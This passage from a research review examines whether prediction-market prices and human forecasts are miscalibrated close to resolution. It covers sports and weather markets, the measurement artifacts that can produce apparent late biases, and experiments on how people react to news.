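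Borghesi's *The Implications of a Reverse Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Prediction Market*, which studies the same league, found across 330,857 trades that favorites did worse than their prices implied, because favorites playing away from home did very poorly late in the season. "Late" here refers to the league's calendar, not to the time left before a contract resolves, so the result isn't evidence that the bias reverses close to resolution. A contract on a December game can be overpriced for days before kickoff.

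### Prices move too little after a late goal

Goals allow a more direct test of the comeback explanation. If traders overrate comebacks, the price of a team that takes the lead late in a match should rise too little.

Goals don't happen at random, so simply comparing prices after goals with prices at other times could give misleading results. Gauriot and Page instead studied shots that hit the goalpost, because whether the ball then bounces in or out is close to luck. Their matches included 5,176 such shots, of which 970 went in. They compared each shot with others that had the opposite result and were taken from almost the same spot, on average 54 centimeters away.

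Traders usually priced the outcome of the shot correctly at once. In the first trades after the shot, the contract on the attacking team was underpriced by 1.1 cents more when the ball went in than when it stayed out. The margin of error was −1.5 to 3.1 cents, so there may have been no error.

The exception was a goal that broke a tie in the last 15 minutes. The first price after such a goal was about 17 cents too low on a $1 contract, compared with similar shots that stayed out. Most of this gap closed quickly, but some remained five minutes later. The estimate is based on 296 shots and is one of 132 comparisons, but it remained significant after Gauriot and Page corrected for the number of tests.

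They also fitted a calibration curve to the first prices after all goals that went in off the post in the last 15 minutes, whatever the score. The curve puts the win rate of a scoring team priced at 80 cents at about 94%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 210 goals, but it fits the Yogi Berra bias, which predicts that favorites will be underpriced.

### A reverse bias that is partly a matter of definition

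Angelini and colleagues used ordinary goals instead of shots off the post. Their Betfair prices, recorded at ten-second intervals, show how abruptly a goal moves the odds. When Southampton took the lead against Manchester United in the 27th minute of a match in May 2014, Southampton's price jumped from 35 to 62 cents, and the price of the draw fell from 31 to 23. The match ended 1–1.

Angelini and colleagues studied 882 matches with at least one goal. The home team scored first in 513 of them and the away team in 369. They took the prices 20 seconds, 50 seconds and five minutes after the first goal, and tested whether the error in each price depended on when the goal came and on the team's price before the match. They found no significant error in the prices of the team that had conceded, but they found errors in both directions in the prices of the team that had scored.

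The fitted equation for home teams implies that if a team with a 20% chance of winning before the match scores first in the 75th minute, its price is about 14 cents too low twenty seconds later. If a home team with a 70% chance scores in the 10th minute, its price is about 8 cents too high. In general, favorites that scored early were overpriced and longshots that scored later were underpriced.

Some of this error disappeared within minutes. For home teams, the link between the error and the pre-match price was no longer statistically significant after 50 seconds, although the link with the timing of the goal persisted. For away teams, the link with the pre-match price was still significant after five minutes. Bets on the underpriced teams at that point would have returned 12% for home teams and 25% for away teams before commission. These figures overstate how well the strategy would work,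 because Angelini and colleagues used the same matches to identify the underpriced teams.

Angelini and colleagues call the pattern a reverse favorite-longshot bias, which seems to contradict Whelan and Page, but they define longshots as teams that had a low price before the match. A weak team that leads 1–0 with ten minutes left may well trade at 80 cents. If that price is too low, an outcome priced as likely is underpriced, which is the ordinary favorite-longshot bias. For late goals by weak teams, Angelini and colleagues therefore agree with Gauriot and Page.

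The overpricing of favorites that score early is a real disagreement, because those teams are favorites by either definition. It resembles the reverse bias that Angelini and colleagues found before kickoff, so it may be the same error continuing after kickoff. Either way, it has little to do with being close to resolution, which is still more than an hour away.

Even their late result isn't specific to the closing minutes. According to the same equation, the home team's price is about as far off after a first goal in the 60th minute as after one in the 80th. So the result is better evidence of slow reactions to surprising goals than of an error that grows toward the end of the match.

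### On Kalshi, the slope jumps in the last ten minutes

*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) reports by far the largest late errors. Moshrefi analyzed about 23 million Kalshi trades, made between March and May 2026, on which team would win a game: 13.0 million in the NBA, 7.1 million in Major League Baseball (MLB) and 2.8 million in the National Hockey League (NHL). He sorted the trades by time left until the market closed, which for these contracts is when the game ends.

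Between four hours and half an hour before the end, prices were close to perfectly calibrated. In hockey, the calibration curve for this period looks the same as the diagonal, and it began to bend only between 30 and 10 minutes before the end. In the last ten minutes, the recalibration slope was 1.62 in the NBA, 2.05 in MLB and 4.56 in the NHL.

The next table shows what these slopes would mean for two prices if the intercept were zero.

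| Price in the last ten minutes | NBA (b = 1.62) | MLB (b = 2.05) | NHL (b = 4.56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | wins 66% | wins 70% | wins 86% |
| 80 cents | wins 90% | wins 94% | wins 99.8% |

The hockey curve looks like a step, which is even more extreme than its slope suggests. Teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won. The win rate rose abruptly around 50 cents, and teams priced well above that almost always won. If hockey traders in the last ten minutes meant their prices as probability estimates, rounding every price to 0 or 100 cents would have made the estimates more accurate.

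They couldn't have done this, because nobody watching a tied game knows that it will end within ten minutes. Sorting trades by the time left until the end, which was unknown when the trades were made, may itself produce part of the step. Moshrefi instead attributes the shape to traders who hold losing positions and pay extra to hedge them. Moshrefi also describes prices as pulled towards 0 or 1, but the slopes imply that prices were too close to 50%.

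The size of the error is less certain than the three slopes make it look. Moshrefi fitted a second curve to the same trades:

true frequency = price^γ / (price^γ + (1 − price)^γ)

In the last ten minutes, γ was between 1.27 and 1.31 in all three leagues. Taking logits of this formula gives logit(true frequency) = γ × logit(price), which is the recalibration line with the intercept fixed at zero, so γ is also a recalibration slope. Moshrefi is reassured that two different models both give a value above 1, but for hockey γ is about 1.3 and the other slope is 4.56. The gap would have to come from either a large intercept or a difference in how Moshrefi fitted the two curves.

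For hockey, the steeper slope fits the results better. Teams priced at 20 cents won close to 0% of the time, and a slope of 4.56 implies 0.2%, while a slope of 1.3 implies 14%. The two estimates for basketball are closer, implying that a team priced at 80 cents wins 86% or 90% of the time.

As with Le's data, the number of trades is a poor guide to the amount of evidence. Only close games still have prices near 40 or 60 cents with ten minutes left, and dramatic finishes attract a lot of trading, so a few such games could strongly influence the curve. All three leagues show an error in the same direction, which is reassuring. The ranking of the leagues, with hockey worst and basketball best, is less certain because it comes from one spring of games.

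These slopes are compatible with the slope of 1.10 that Le found for Kalshi sports contracts in the last hour. Many of that hour's trades came from the period when Moshrefi's curves were still near the diagonal. Le also covers a wider range of sports and leaves out the most extreme prices.

### Weather traders make the opposite mistake

In the Polymarket temperature markets that Qiu and Qiu studied, the error builds up over hours and is in the opposite direction, with favorites overpriced. The full data covers 2,189 daily events in ten cities, from Atlanta to Tokyo. When they grouped prices more finely, the largest error was 11.2 percentage points, for prices between 70 and 90 cents six hours before the day's temperature peak. Giving each city equal weight barely changed the results, so no single unusual city explains them.

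Their rule of betting against these favorites would have made about 51% in July. Only 20.7% of its 184 trades won, but a winning "no" share paid out around 7.5 times its cost.

At that payout, the rule needed about 25 wins to break even before fees, and it got 38. The margin of error is so wide because the whole profit came from about 13 extra wins. One month of data supports the view that these favorites were overpriced, but allows only a very rough estimate of how much.

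The equivalent test on longshots had a very different result. Qiu and Qiu bought the "no" side of ranges priced at 10 cents or less, between 48 and 30 hours before the peak. These 11,924 trades won 97.8% of the time but lost 0.23% overall after fees, because each "no" share cost nearly a dollar and a single loss wiped out dozens of small gains. The later overpricing of favorites may be large enough to matter in practice, unlike this early overpricing of weather longshots.

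Sports traders underprice the leading outcome in the last 10 or 15 minutes, while weather traders overprice it during the last 12 hours. The difference in timescale doesn't explain these opposite errors, because Moshrefi found nearly perfect prices in the middle hours of a sports contract, when the weather error was already large.

### The findings side by side

The table shows how each study defines "late", which ranges from the last ten minutes of a game to the last weeks of a season.

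| Study | Clock | Domain | Direction of the late error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | Last minutes of the game | US sports, Intrade | Longshots overpriced |
| Whelan | Real time since kickoff, up to 105 minutes | Soccer, Betfair | Longshots overpriced |
| Whelan | Last odds quoted during the game | Premier League and NBA, bookmakers | Longshots overpriced |
| Gauriot and Page | Match clock, last 15 minutes | Soccer, Betfair | Favorites underpriced, especially after a goal |
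| Angelini and colleagues | Time since the first goal | Premier League, Betfair | Pre-match longshots underpriced after scoring late |
| Borghesi | Any time after kickoff | NFL, Tradesports | Longshots overpriced, and prices too high overall |
| Borghesi | Stage of the season | NFL, prediction market | Away favorites overpriced late in the season |
| Moshrefi | Time to the end of the game, last 10 minutes | NBA, MLB and NHL, Kalshi | Prices too close to 50% |
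| Qiu and Qiu | Time to the temperature peak, last 12 hours | Weather, Polymarket | Favorites overpriced |

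## How much of the late error is produced by the way it is measured?

Measurement probably accounts for much of the step-shaped curve that Moshrefi found for hockey on Kalshi, and for some of the basketball error. It can't easily explain why longshots were overpriced late in soccer matches. Fair prices can look badly miscalibrated if an analyst sorts them by something nobody knew at the time of the trades, such as when the game would end. Late prices, careless averaging and repeated trades on the same event cause further measurement problems.

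### Events that happen early

An election has a fixed date, but a resignation or an earthquake can happen at any time before a deadline. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether a different minister will resign by 31 December, and each minister has a 20% chance of resigning, spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, about ten ministers have resigned, and their questions are settled as "yes". The other 90 or so stay open, because a question can't be settled as "no" until the year ends.

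An analyst who collects the settled questions in July finds ten forecasts of 20% and ten resignations. If the data also includes 100 older questions with a 20% chance, whose deadlines have passed, about 20 of those resolved yes. In total, about 30 of the 110 questions resolved yes, or 27%, so the forecasts look too low even though each gave the correct probability.

Lehmann (2025) simulated this problem in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, using 100,000 independent events. Each event had its own deadline and its own bell-shaped distribution of dates on which it might happen. At the start, a perfect forecaster who knew these distributions gave the exact probability that each event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann then checked the forecasts at ten evenly spaced dates. At the first nine, events had happened more often than the forecaster predicted. The predicted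 and observed frequencies matched only at the tenth, when every deadline had passed.

The effect also shows up in real forecasts. In August 2024, Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 settled questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast for reputation instead of money. Only 35 of the questions had deadlines after the collection date. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including these 35 questions raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. That is a large effect for 1.7% of the questions, but small compared with the 10-point error in weather favorites.

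This bias raises the share of yes answers at every probability, so it mainly affects the intercept. It makes longshots look underpriced, which is the opposite of the late error in sports. But the direction depends on how the question is worded. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so anyone who scores that question in 2025 must already know the answer is no. A language model that knows when its test takes place could work this out without forecasting. In one set of past questions used to test models, at least 3.8% had settled early in this way, and in another at least 10% revealed their answers.

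The remedy is to keep only questions whose deadlines have passed, even if this means discarding some that have already been settled. The wait can be long. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, and in 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck an area where it had put the chance of one above 6.7 at under 10%. The forecasts may look too low so far, but nobody can check them fully until 2038. Lehmann would prefer forecasters to give a probability for each year, which people could check along the way.

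### Sorting trades by when the game ended

Waiting until every deadline has passed doesn't help if the analyst then sorts forecasts by the time left until the actual end. In an invented hockey example, a team is losing with a few minutes left. In regulation (normal playing time), it has a 2.5% chance of winning, a 62.5% chance of losing and a 35% chance of tying. A tie leads to overtime, which either team is equally likely to win. The table shows what happens in 1,000 such games.

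| How the game goes | Games | Wins for the trailing team |
|---|---|---|
| The team wins in regulation | 25 | 25 |
| The team loses in regulation | 625 | 0 |
| The game goes to overtime | 350 | 175 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 |

The team wins 200 games out of 1,000, so the fair price is 20 cents. If an analyst looks only at trades made within ten minutes of the end, and overtime puts the end more than ten minutes away, the analyst sees only the 650 games that ended in regulation. The team won 25 of those, or 3.8%. Its opponents, at a fair price of 80 cents, won 96.2%. These prices have a recalibration slope of 2.3 even though nobody made a mistake. Trades in the other 350 games fall in a group further from the end, where the same 20-cent team won half the time.

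Moshrefi describes the market's close as the scheduled end of trading, but nobody can schedule the exact end of a hockey game in advance. According to *Market Lifecycle*, a page of Kalshi's technical documentation, Kalshi may set a sports market's closing time well into the future, in case the game is rescheduled, and can move it earlier later on. The closing times in Moshrefi's data are therefore almost certainly the revised ones, so the last ten minutes are counted back from the actual end.

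In hockey, this could explain a large part of the curve. A team that trails late usually has to tie the game before it can win, so if the game ends within ten minutes, that team has nearly always lost. The effect gets stronger as time runs out. A team with a 0.5% chance of winning in regulation and a 39% chance of a tie has a fair price of 20 cents, but it wins only 0.8% of the games that end in regulation. This gives a slope of about 3.5, not far from Moshrefi's 4.56.

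The explanation works less well at 40 cents. Late in a hockey game, a team at that price may well be tied with a slightly stronger opponent. It should then win around 40% of the time even if the game ends soon, but Moshrefi found that such teams almost never won. Traders may really have misjudged these games, or there may have been too few of them to tell.

Baseball has a similar problem, because a comeback makes the game longer. If the visiting team is still behind after the top of the ninth inning, the game is over, but if it has tied the game or taken the lead, the home team bats again.

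Basketball leaves less room for this effect. In the data behind *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, 69 of 1,438 NBA games, or about 5%, went to overtime. The share must be higher among games that are still close near the end. Suppose a 20-cent team has a 15% chance of winning in regulation and a 10% chance of reaching overtime. It would then win 16.7% of the games that end in regulation, which gives a slope of 1.16, compared with Moshrefi's 1.62. But fouls and timeouts also stretch the last minutes of close games, so the full effect could be larger than the effect of overtime alone.

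The ranking of the leagues doesn't show how much of the late error comes from the way it is measured. Moshrefi links the larger error in hockey to the fact that its late outcomes depend on single, sudden events. But choosing observations by how close they are to the game's actual end would also make hockey's error the largest, because its games are often decided by one goal and overtime is common.

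A better test would group the same trades by the game clock, which traders can see. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* matches Kalshi prices to the state of each NBA game, minute by minute, and compares them with a separate estimate of each team's chance of winning. When that estimate moved by 10 percentage points in a minute, the price moved by only about 6.4. Part of the remaining movement followed over the next few minutes. This comparison doesn't depend on knowing when the game would end, so basketball prices do seem to contain a real error during play. But the error is in how quickly prices react, and the comparison doesn't give a calibration slope for the last ten minutes.

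The soccer evidence is more reliable here because Whelan measured time from kickoff and Gauriot and Page used the match clock, so neither result depends on knowing when the match would end. Late longshots were still overpriced. I would therefore accept the direction of Moshrefi's result but not use the hockey slope to correct prices.

### The same problem in politics and weather

A contract with a deadline often closes early because the event has happened. Kalshi tries to settle markets early when events allow, according to its help page *When do markets close and settle?* If a contract on a minister's resignation has a December deadline but closes in March, the minister probably resigned. In that case, every yes contract bought for 20 cents in the last hour before closing pays out, which makes longshots look underpriced.

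Le also sorted trades by closing time, which could affect the political results. But this would shift them towards yes, and Le's political intercepts average almost zero. It would also make cheap contracts look better than they were, so it probably didn't cause the classic bias that Le found in politics.

In weather markets, counting back from the day's temperature peak can make favorites look overpriced. Suppose that on 100 afternoons traders think there is an 80% chance that the peak has already passed, and on 80 of them it has. An analysis of prices before the peak excludes the trades from those 80 days. It keeps the trades from the other 20, when the temperature is still rising and many of the favorites lose.

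This could distort the results of Qiu and Qiu in the last hour or two before the peak. It is much less likely to matter six hours before, when few traders would think the peak had passed. Qiu and Qiu found the largest error at six hours, so the overpricing of weather favorites is probably real. Using a fixed local time, such as noon, would remove the doubt.

Studies that use the last price before the end have a similar problem. A longshot's price is the last one only if no comeback follows, because a comeback would lead to new trades at higher prices. This may have increased the very large losses that Whelan found on bets at bookmakers' last odds. It matters less for Bürgi and colleagues' last trades on Kalshi, because they found a bias of about the same size several days earlier.

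### Prices from after the answer was known

Trading can continue after everyone knows the outcome. Suppose a winning candidate's contract trades at 70 cents the evening before an election and 99 cents the morning after. The squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.0001 because the result is known, not because anyone made a better forecast. If two exchanges have equally accurate prices before the election, the one that takes longer to close its market will look more accurate when prices are scored a day before closing.

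Minimum prices and old offers can also make a market look biased. Kalshi contracts can't trade below one cent, so anyone who buys a contract that has already lost pays at least a cent and loses all of it. At one cent, the price is off by only one point, but the return is −100%. Some traders may forget to withdraw an offer to buy at, say, 20 cents after that side can no longer win. If someone sells to them, the trade looks like a badly overpriced longshot, although the buyer may just have stopped watching.

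Le avoids most of the one-cent trades by leaving out prices below 5 cents. On Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe excluded purchases at 2 cents or less and found that the remaining longshots still lost nearly 24%, with each dollar counted equally and a margin of error from 13% to 35%. The very cheapest contracts therefore don't explain the loss on Polymarket longshots, although excluding them can't remove forgotten offers at higher prices.

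### Averages that create a bias

Many calibration charts put prices into bins, such as 0 to 5 cents, and compare the share of winners with the middle of the bin. This makes well-calibrated prices look miscalibrated when they bunch up at one end. If most contracts in that bin trade at one cent, their average price might be 1.2 cents. With perfect calibration, 1.2% of them would pay out, less than half the midpoint of 2.5%. If prices in the bin from 95 to 100 cents bunch up near 99 cents in the same way, 98.8% would pay out, compared with a midpoint of 97.5%.

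Together, these two bins look like a favorite-longshot bias with a slope of about 1.2. This false bias can grow as resolution approaches, because more prices move towards 0 and 100 cents. Qiu and Qiu avoid it by plotting the average price in each bin, and Le avoids it by fitting a line to the individual prices.

Averaging returns is valid, but it measures something different from averaging errors in probability. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave each Polymarket contract equal weight, longshots lost 6.3% on average, even though they paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied.

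Two made-up contracts show how this can happen. One costs 1 cent and pays out 0.5% of the time, so it loses 50% on average. The other costs 8 cents and pays out 9.5% of the time, so it gains about 19%. The average return is a loss of almost 16%, but on average the contracts pay out half a percentage point more often than their prices imply. A study that reports only returns could easily lead readers to think that cheap contracts in general pay out too rarely.

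### A million trades on one game

Trades on the same game share one result, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of trades on different games. Kalshi also lists a separate contract for each team in a game, which doubles the number of contracts without adding another result.

Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, measured estimation error in a simplified version of American football. The ball moves one step left or right at random, reaching either end of the field scores a point, and a coin toss settles a tie. These rules let them calculate the true chance of winning at every moment. They simulated 4,101 games of 56 plays each, the size of a real football dataset, and trained a standard machine-learning model to estimate those chances.

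The model was about as accurate as one trained on half as much independent data. Ordinary margins of error were too narrow because they did not account for the shared results. The margins had to be 6.3 percentage points wide on average to contain the true probability 90% of the time.

The problem can be much worse in markets, because thousands of trades may occur at nearly the same price on the same event. Le's standard errors grew about 50-fold after allowing for shared outcomes. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, this is equivalent to one independent observation for every 2,500 trades. The 58.7 million Kalshi trades in Le's calibration analysis would then be equivalent to roughly 23,000 independent ones. That is still a decent sample overall, but it is small once Le divides it into 216 groups.

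Moshrefi weighted each price by its number of trades, so a few dramatic finishes with heavy trading could have a large effect on the slopes. Resampling whole games at random would show how much the slopes depend on them.

### Three answers from the same Polymarket trades

Even after adjusting the margin of error for shared outcomes, the analyst has to decide how much weight to give each event. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated the return on Polymarket purchases priced below 10 cents in three ways.

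| What gets equal weight | Return on longshots | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

The average longshot return is −6.3% when each contract counts equally and +4.1% when each event does. Nearly all of this difference arises because some events contain far more contracts than others. Events with more than 25 contracts make up less than 1% of the events with longshot purchases but 15% of the contracts, and the average longshot return across those contracts was −34%. These events therefore pull down the first average but barely affect the second.

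Returns don't always worsen as the number of contracts in an event increases. Longshots in events with two to five contracts gained about 40% on average, while those in single-contract events lost about 2%.

Counting each dollar equally gives the largest loss because people spent more on longshots in events where longshots did badly. This estimate is also the least certain, because a few heavily traded events influence it so much that its margin of error includes a gain of 8%.

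Counting dollars shows what longshot buyers lost per dollar, while counting contracts shows how well the price of a typical contract works as a probability. Counting events keeps an event with many candidates from determining the result. A claim that "longshots on Polymarket are overpriced" needs support from more than one of these three figures.

The result also depends on the price below which a contract counts as a longshot. With a limit of 20 cents, all three methods show a loss, of 8.9% per dollar, 14.9% per contract and 4.9% per event. With a limit of 5 cents, the loss per contract almost disappears and the result per event is a gain of 8%.

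Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also looked at longshots bought in the last day before the market's scheduled close, which traders could know in advance. These lost 10.9% per dollar and 13.1% per contract, but only 0.9% per event. The losses suggest some overpricing of longshots near the deadline on Polymarket, but the paper gives no margins of error for them.

Their results also depend heavily on which markets are included. When they kept only markets scheduled to close at least 90 days before their data ended, the average return per contract went from a loss of 6.3% to a gain of 30.7%. This rule guards against surprisingly-early bias, but it also removes the newest markets, so early settlement may not explain all of the change. The return per dollar stayed negative, at −24.4%.

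### What to look for in an estimate

An estimate of calibration close to resolution is much easier to trust if it meets these conditions:

- The clock uses information that traders had, such as the scheduled deadline or the time shown on the game clock.
- Every question's deadline has passed, including those of questions that settled early.
- The prices come from before the outcome was known.
- Bins use average prices, and the results include errors in percentage points as well as returns.
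- The margins of error come from resampling whole events.
- The direction of the bias stays the same when contracts, dollars and events each get equal weight, or the analyst explains why one of these is the right choice.

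## How do human forecasters revise their probabilities as a deadline nears?

A market price depends on what traders believe, but also on fees, budgets and how long their money is tied up. Forecasting tournaments avoid these complications by asking people for a probability and scoring the answer. In one very large tournament, forecasters grew more confident at about the same rate as they grew more accurate, and stayed slightly overconfident throughout. Experiments and betting data suggest that people react too little to strong news, and that such news tends to come late. Very little of the evidence isolates the last few days before a deadline.

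### How far a forecast should fall when nothing happens

Suppose a minister has a 30% chance of resigning in the next 90 days, and the risk is the same every day. The chance of lasting all 90 days is 70%, which works out at a daily risk of about 0.4%. If the minister is still in office with d days left, the correct forecast is:

probability = 1 − 0.7^(d/90)

| Days left | Correct forecast if nothing has happened |
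|---|---|
| 90 | 30% |
| 60 | 21.2% |
| 30 | 11.2% |
| 10 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 0.4% |

A forecaster who still says 30% with ten days left is overestimating the true probability by a factor of nearly eight. On a calibration curve, this mistake would look like an overpriced longshot. If the question were whether the minister would stay in office, the correct forecast would rise from 70% to 96.1% over the same period, and a forecaster who stayed at 70% would be underpricing a favorite.

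The daily risk isn't always constant. If the minister's fate depends on a party vote on day 90, the forecast should stay near 30% until the vote. If nobody knows how secure the minister is, each quiet week is also evidence that the position is safe, so the forecast should fall faster than in the table.

### Why a rational forecast still has no predictable drift

A forecaster who expects, on average, to give a lower probability next week should give that lower probability today. A rational forecast therefore has no predictable drift, which seems to contradict the table.

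The table covers only the ministers who stay. Of 1,000 ministers in this position, about 272 will have resigned after 80 days, and their forecasts will have jumped to 100%. Forecasts for the other 728 will have drifted down to 3.9%, so the average across all 1,000 is still 30%. Anyone who looks only at open questions will see forecasts fall. A similar selection effect made events seem too frequent in Lehmann's early look at settled Metaculus questions.

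The absence of drift also determines how much a forecast should move. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, use this to test for overreaction without knowing the true probabilities. They define a forecast's movement as the square of its change, and the uncertainty of a forecast p as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. For a rational forecaster, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty.

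For example, a forecast of 25% might be equally likely to go to 50% or to 0%. Either way it changes by 0.25, so the movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. Uncertainty starts at 0.1875 and ends at either 0.25 or 0, which average 0.125. It therefore also falls by 0.0625 on average. The two are equal whenever the new forecast, p₁, equals the old one, p₀, on average, because both then equal the average of p₁² minus p₀².

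If a forecast moves more than its uncertainty falls, the forecaster is probably overreacting to news. For example, a forecast that goes from 50% to 53% and back has moved but is no more certain than when it started. Movement smaller than the fall in uncertainty suggests underreaction.

### People pay little attention to the length of the window

A resignation should be clearly more likely within six months than within three. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Gardner, reports forecasts of whether Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall. Ordinary forecasters gave a 40% chance for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters, who were chosen for their past accuracy, gave 15% and 24%.

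If the risk is constant, a 40% chance over three months implies 64% over six, and 15% implies 28%. The superforecasters were therefore close to consistent, while the ordinary forecasters almost ignored the deadline. People who ignore the deadline at the start may also fail to lower their forecasts as it approaches. But this is only indirect evidence, because the comparison uses two windows with the same starting date and doesn't follow anyone through the last days of a question.

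Giglio and Shue (2014) found that stock prices similarly reacted too little to the passage of time after companies announced a merger. Augenblick and colleagues interpret this as inattention, since a day without news is easy to overlook.

### Too much from weak news, too little from strong news

Forecasters also have to respond to news that does arrive. Augenblick and colleagues measure its strength, S, by how far it should shift the logit of a probability. In their model, people can tell whether news is good or bad for an outcome, but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Because they know that their estimate is rough, they shade it towards the strength of typical news. On average, they perceive a strength of:

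perceived strength = k × S^β

A perfect judge would have k = 1 and β = 1. A β below 1 means people respond too weakly to differences in the strength of news, so they overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. β is lower when their estimates are vaguer.

The first experiment tested this on 500 people recruited online. A computer chose one of two card decks at random, drew a card from it and showed its suit. One deck had more diamonds, and the other had more spades in the same proportion. Participants then gave the probability that the card came from each deck. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the exact answer hard to work out mentally. Their composition varied across 16 levels of strength.

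The estimates were 0.88 for k and 0.76 for β. On the fitted curve, a card that should raise a probability from 50% to 55% raises it to about 56.5%, while one that should raise it to 90% raises it to only about 83%. The curve shows overreaction when the correct answer is below 64% and underreaction when it is above. Participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong.

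Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction. The comparable ones had never used a single signal weak enough that it should move people from 50% to less than 60%, so they missed the range where overreaction is common. In a second experiment, 500 people each answered questions with starting probabilities of 50%, 33% and 25%. The pattern was the same, with a β of 0.61. In both experiments, the error shrank as participants gained practice, which fits the model.

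### The same baskets, early and late in a game

To get closer to real forecasting than card decks allow, Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans about imaginary NBA games in their third experiment. The fans learned the score, the time left and one team's chance of winning. They then saw four possessions, each ending in a basket or a miss, and re-estimated that chance after each one. The researchers compared the fans' estimates with those from a public calculator based on past games.

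Each sequence began with 2 minutes 40 seconds left in one of the four quarters. A basket near the end of the fourth quarter is much stronger evidence of who will win than the same basket in the first. Fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the appropriate weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it. They shifted from overreacting to underreacting around the third quarter.

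If a late basket should raise a team's chance from 55% to 70%, a forecaster who gives it two-thirds weight would raise the chance to only about 65%. Gauriot and Page found an error in the same direction in soccer, where prices rose too little after late goals. This basketball study provides some of the clearest evidence about people's own judgments near resolution, because the fourth-quarter questions covered roughly the last three minutes of a game and participants knew the time left. However, the games were fictional, and only ten participants were chosen to have a chance at a $50 bonus.

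The model might also apply to days without news, at least for people who notice them. In the minister example, one quiet day at the start barely changes the odds of a resignation, but going from two days left to one halves them. In the first card experiment, people already underreacted to evidence of that strength. Forecasters might therefore lower their probabilities too slowly at the very end, though none of these experiments tested how people react to an absence of news.

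### Betting and options markets show the same switch

Augenblick and colleagues studied more than 5 million real-money Betfair transactions from about 260,000 games between 2006 and 2014. They divided each sport's average game into 24 equal periods, counted from the start, and calculated average movement and average uncertainty reduction in each. Counting from the start avoids the hindsight problem of counting back from the end, because traders knew how long a game had been running.

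In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game and too little later. In basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to where it came in the experiment. After the switch, prices moved too little until the end of the game in every sport except hockey, where this pattern did not hold in the final period.

They also fitted a line predicting movement from uncertainty reduction across the 24 periods. Rational prices would give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 (this slope is different from the recalibration slope). A positive intercept means too much movement when there is little to learn, and a slope below 1 means that movement rises less than uncertainty reduction does as news gets stronger.

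| Market | Events | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 175,026 | 0.0009 | 0.918 |
| Basketball | 48,430 | 0.0018 | 0.806 |
| Baseball | 16,536 | 0.0026 | 0.889 |
| Hockey | 19,445 | 0.0018 | 0.945 |
| American football | 3,212 | 0.0015 | 0.912 |
| S&P 500 options | 955 | 0.0065 | 0.680 |

The intercepts are small. The one for basketball is about 0.0018, which is the movement added when a price rises 3 cents and falls back. Hockey has the slope closest to 1, but it had by far the largest late error in Moshrefi's Kalshi data. The two measures differ, but the contrast is another reason to suspect that much of Moshrefi's hockey result came from sorting trades by when the game ended. The soccer result isn't fully independent of Gauriot and Page's, because both use Betfair matches from the same years.

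The options data covers a much longer period before resolution, the last 100 trading days. An option is a contract whose value depends on a later price, here the level of the S&P 500 share index on a fixed date, so option prices imply a probability for each range in which the index might end up. The researchers followed these probabilities using data from 1996 to 2018. For most of the 100 days, the probabilities moved back and forth while uncertainty hardly fell. About ten trading days before expiration, the pattern reversed and the probabilities began to move too little.

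Option prices also reflect how much investors fear a crash, but adjusting for this raised the slope only to 0.733. The data has one price a day, so it can't show what happens in the final hours. Other errors, such as base-rate neglect (giving too little weight to what one already knew), could also produce some of the excess movement.

Page and Clemen found that prices months before resolution are too close to 50%. Overreaction to weak early news doesn't explain this, since if anything it should push prices too far from 50%. A price can be too close to 50% and still move too much, because calibration is about the price's level, not how much it changes. Underreaction to strong news better matches the late errors in sport, where favorites are underpriced after decisive events.

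### Confidence and accuracy rise together in a tournament

The best evidence on people's own forecasts over weeks and months comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament funded by the US intelligence community. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017), Moore, Swift and colleagues analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years. The 344 questions included whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011.

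One study compared the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome they considered most likely with how often such outcomes happened. On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time. This overconfidence of about 2 percentage points is much smaller than the 9 points typical of earlier studies, most of which weren't about forecasting.

The forecasters grew more confident and more accurate at almost the same rate as a question's closing day approached. They were slightly overconfident throughout, by about the same amount.

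The worst errors were extreme forecasts made early in a question's life. Forecasters were completely certain in 7.8% of forecasts, but only 84% of those were right. When they were 95% confident, they were right 90% of the time. Forecasts made with more than 95% confidence were generally no more accurate than those made with 86% to 95%. These extreme forecasts did especially badly early on, and became more reliable as the deadline approached.

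These results provide limited evidence about calibration in the last few days. Moore and colleagues drew calibration curves for each fifth of a question's life. The average question was open for 114 days, so its last fifth lasted more than three weeks. The paper also reports average Brier scores of 0.14 in the last week and 0.10 on the last day. Those scores show that forecasts got more accurate, but they don't separate calibration from discrimination. The paper also measures time remaining to the day a question closed, which forecasters couldn't always know in advance if an event could settle the question early.

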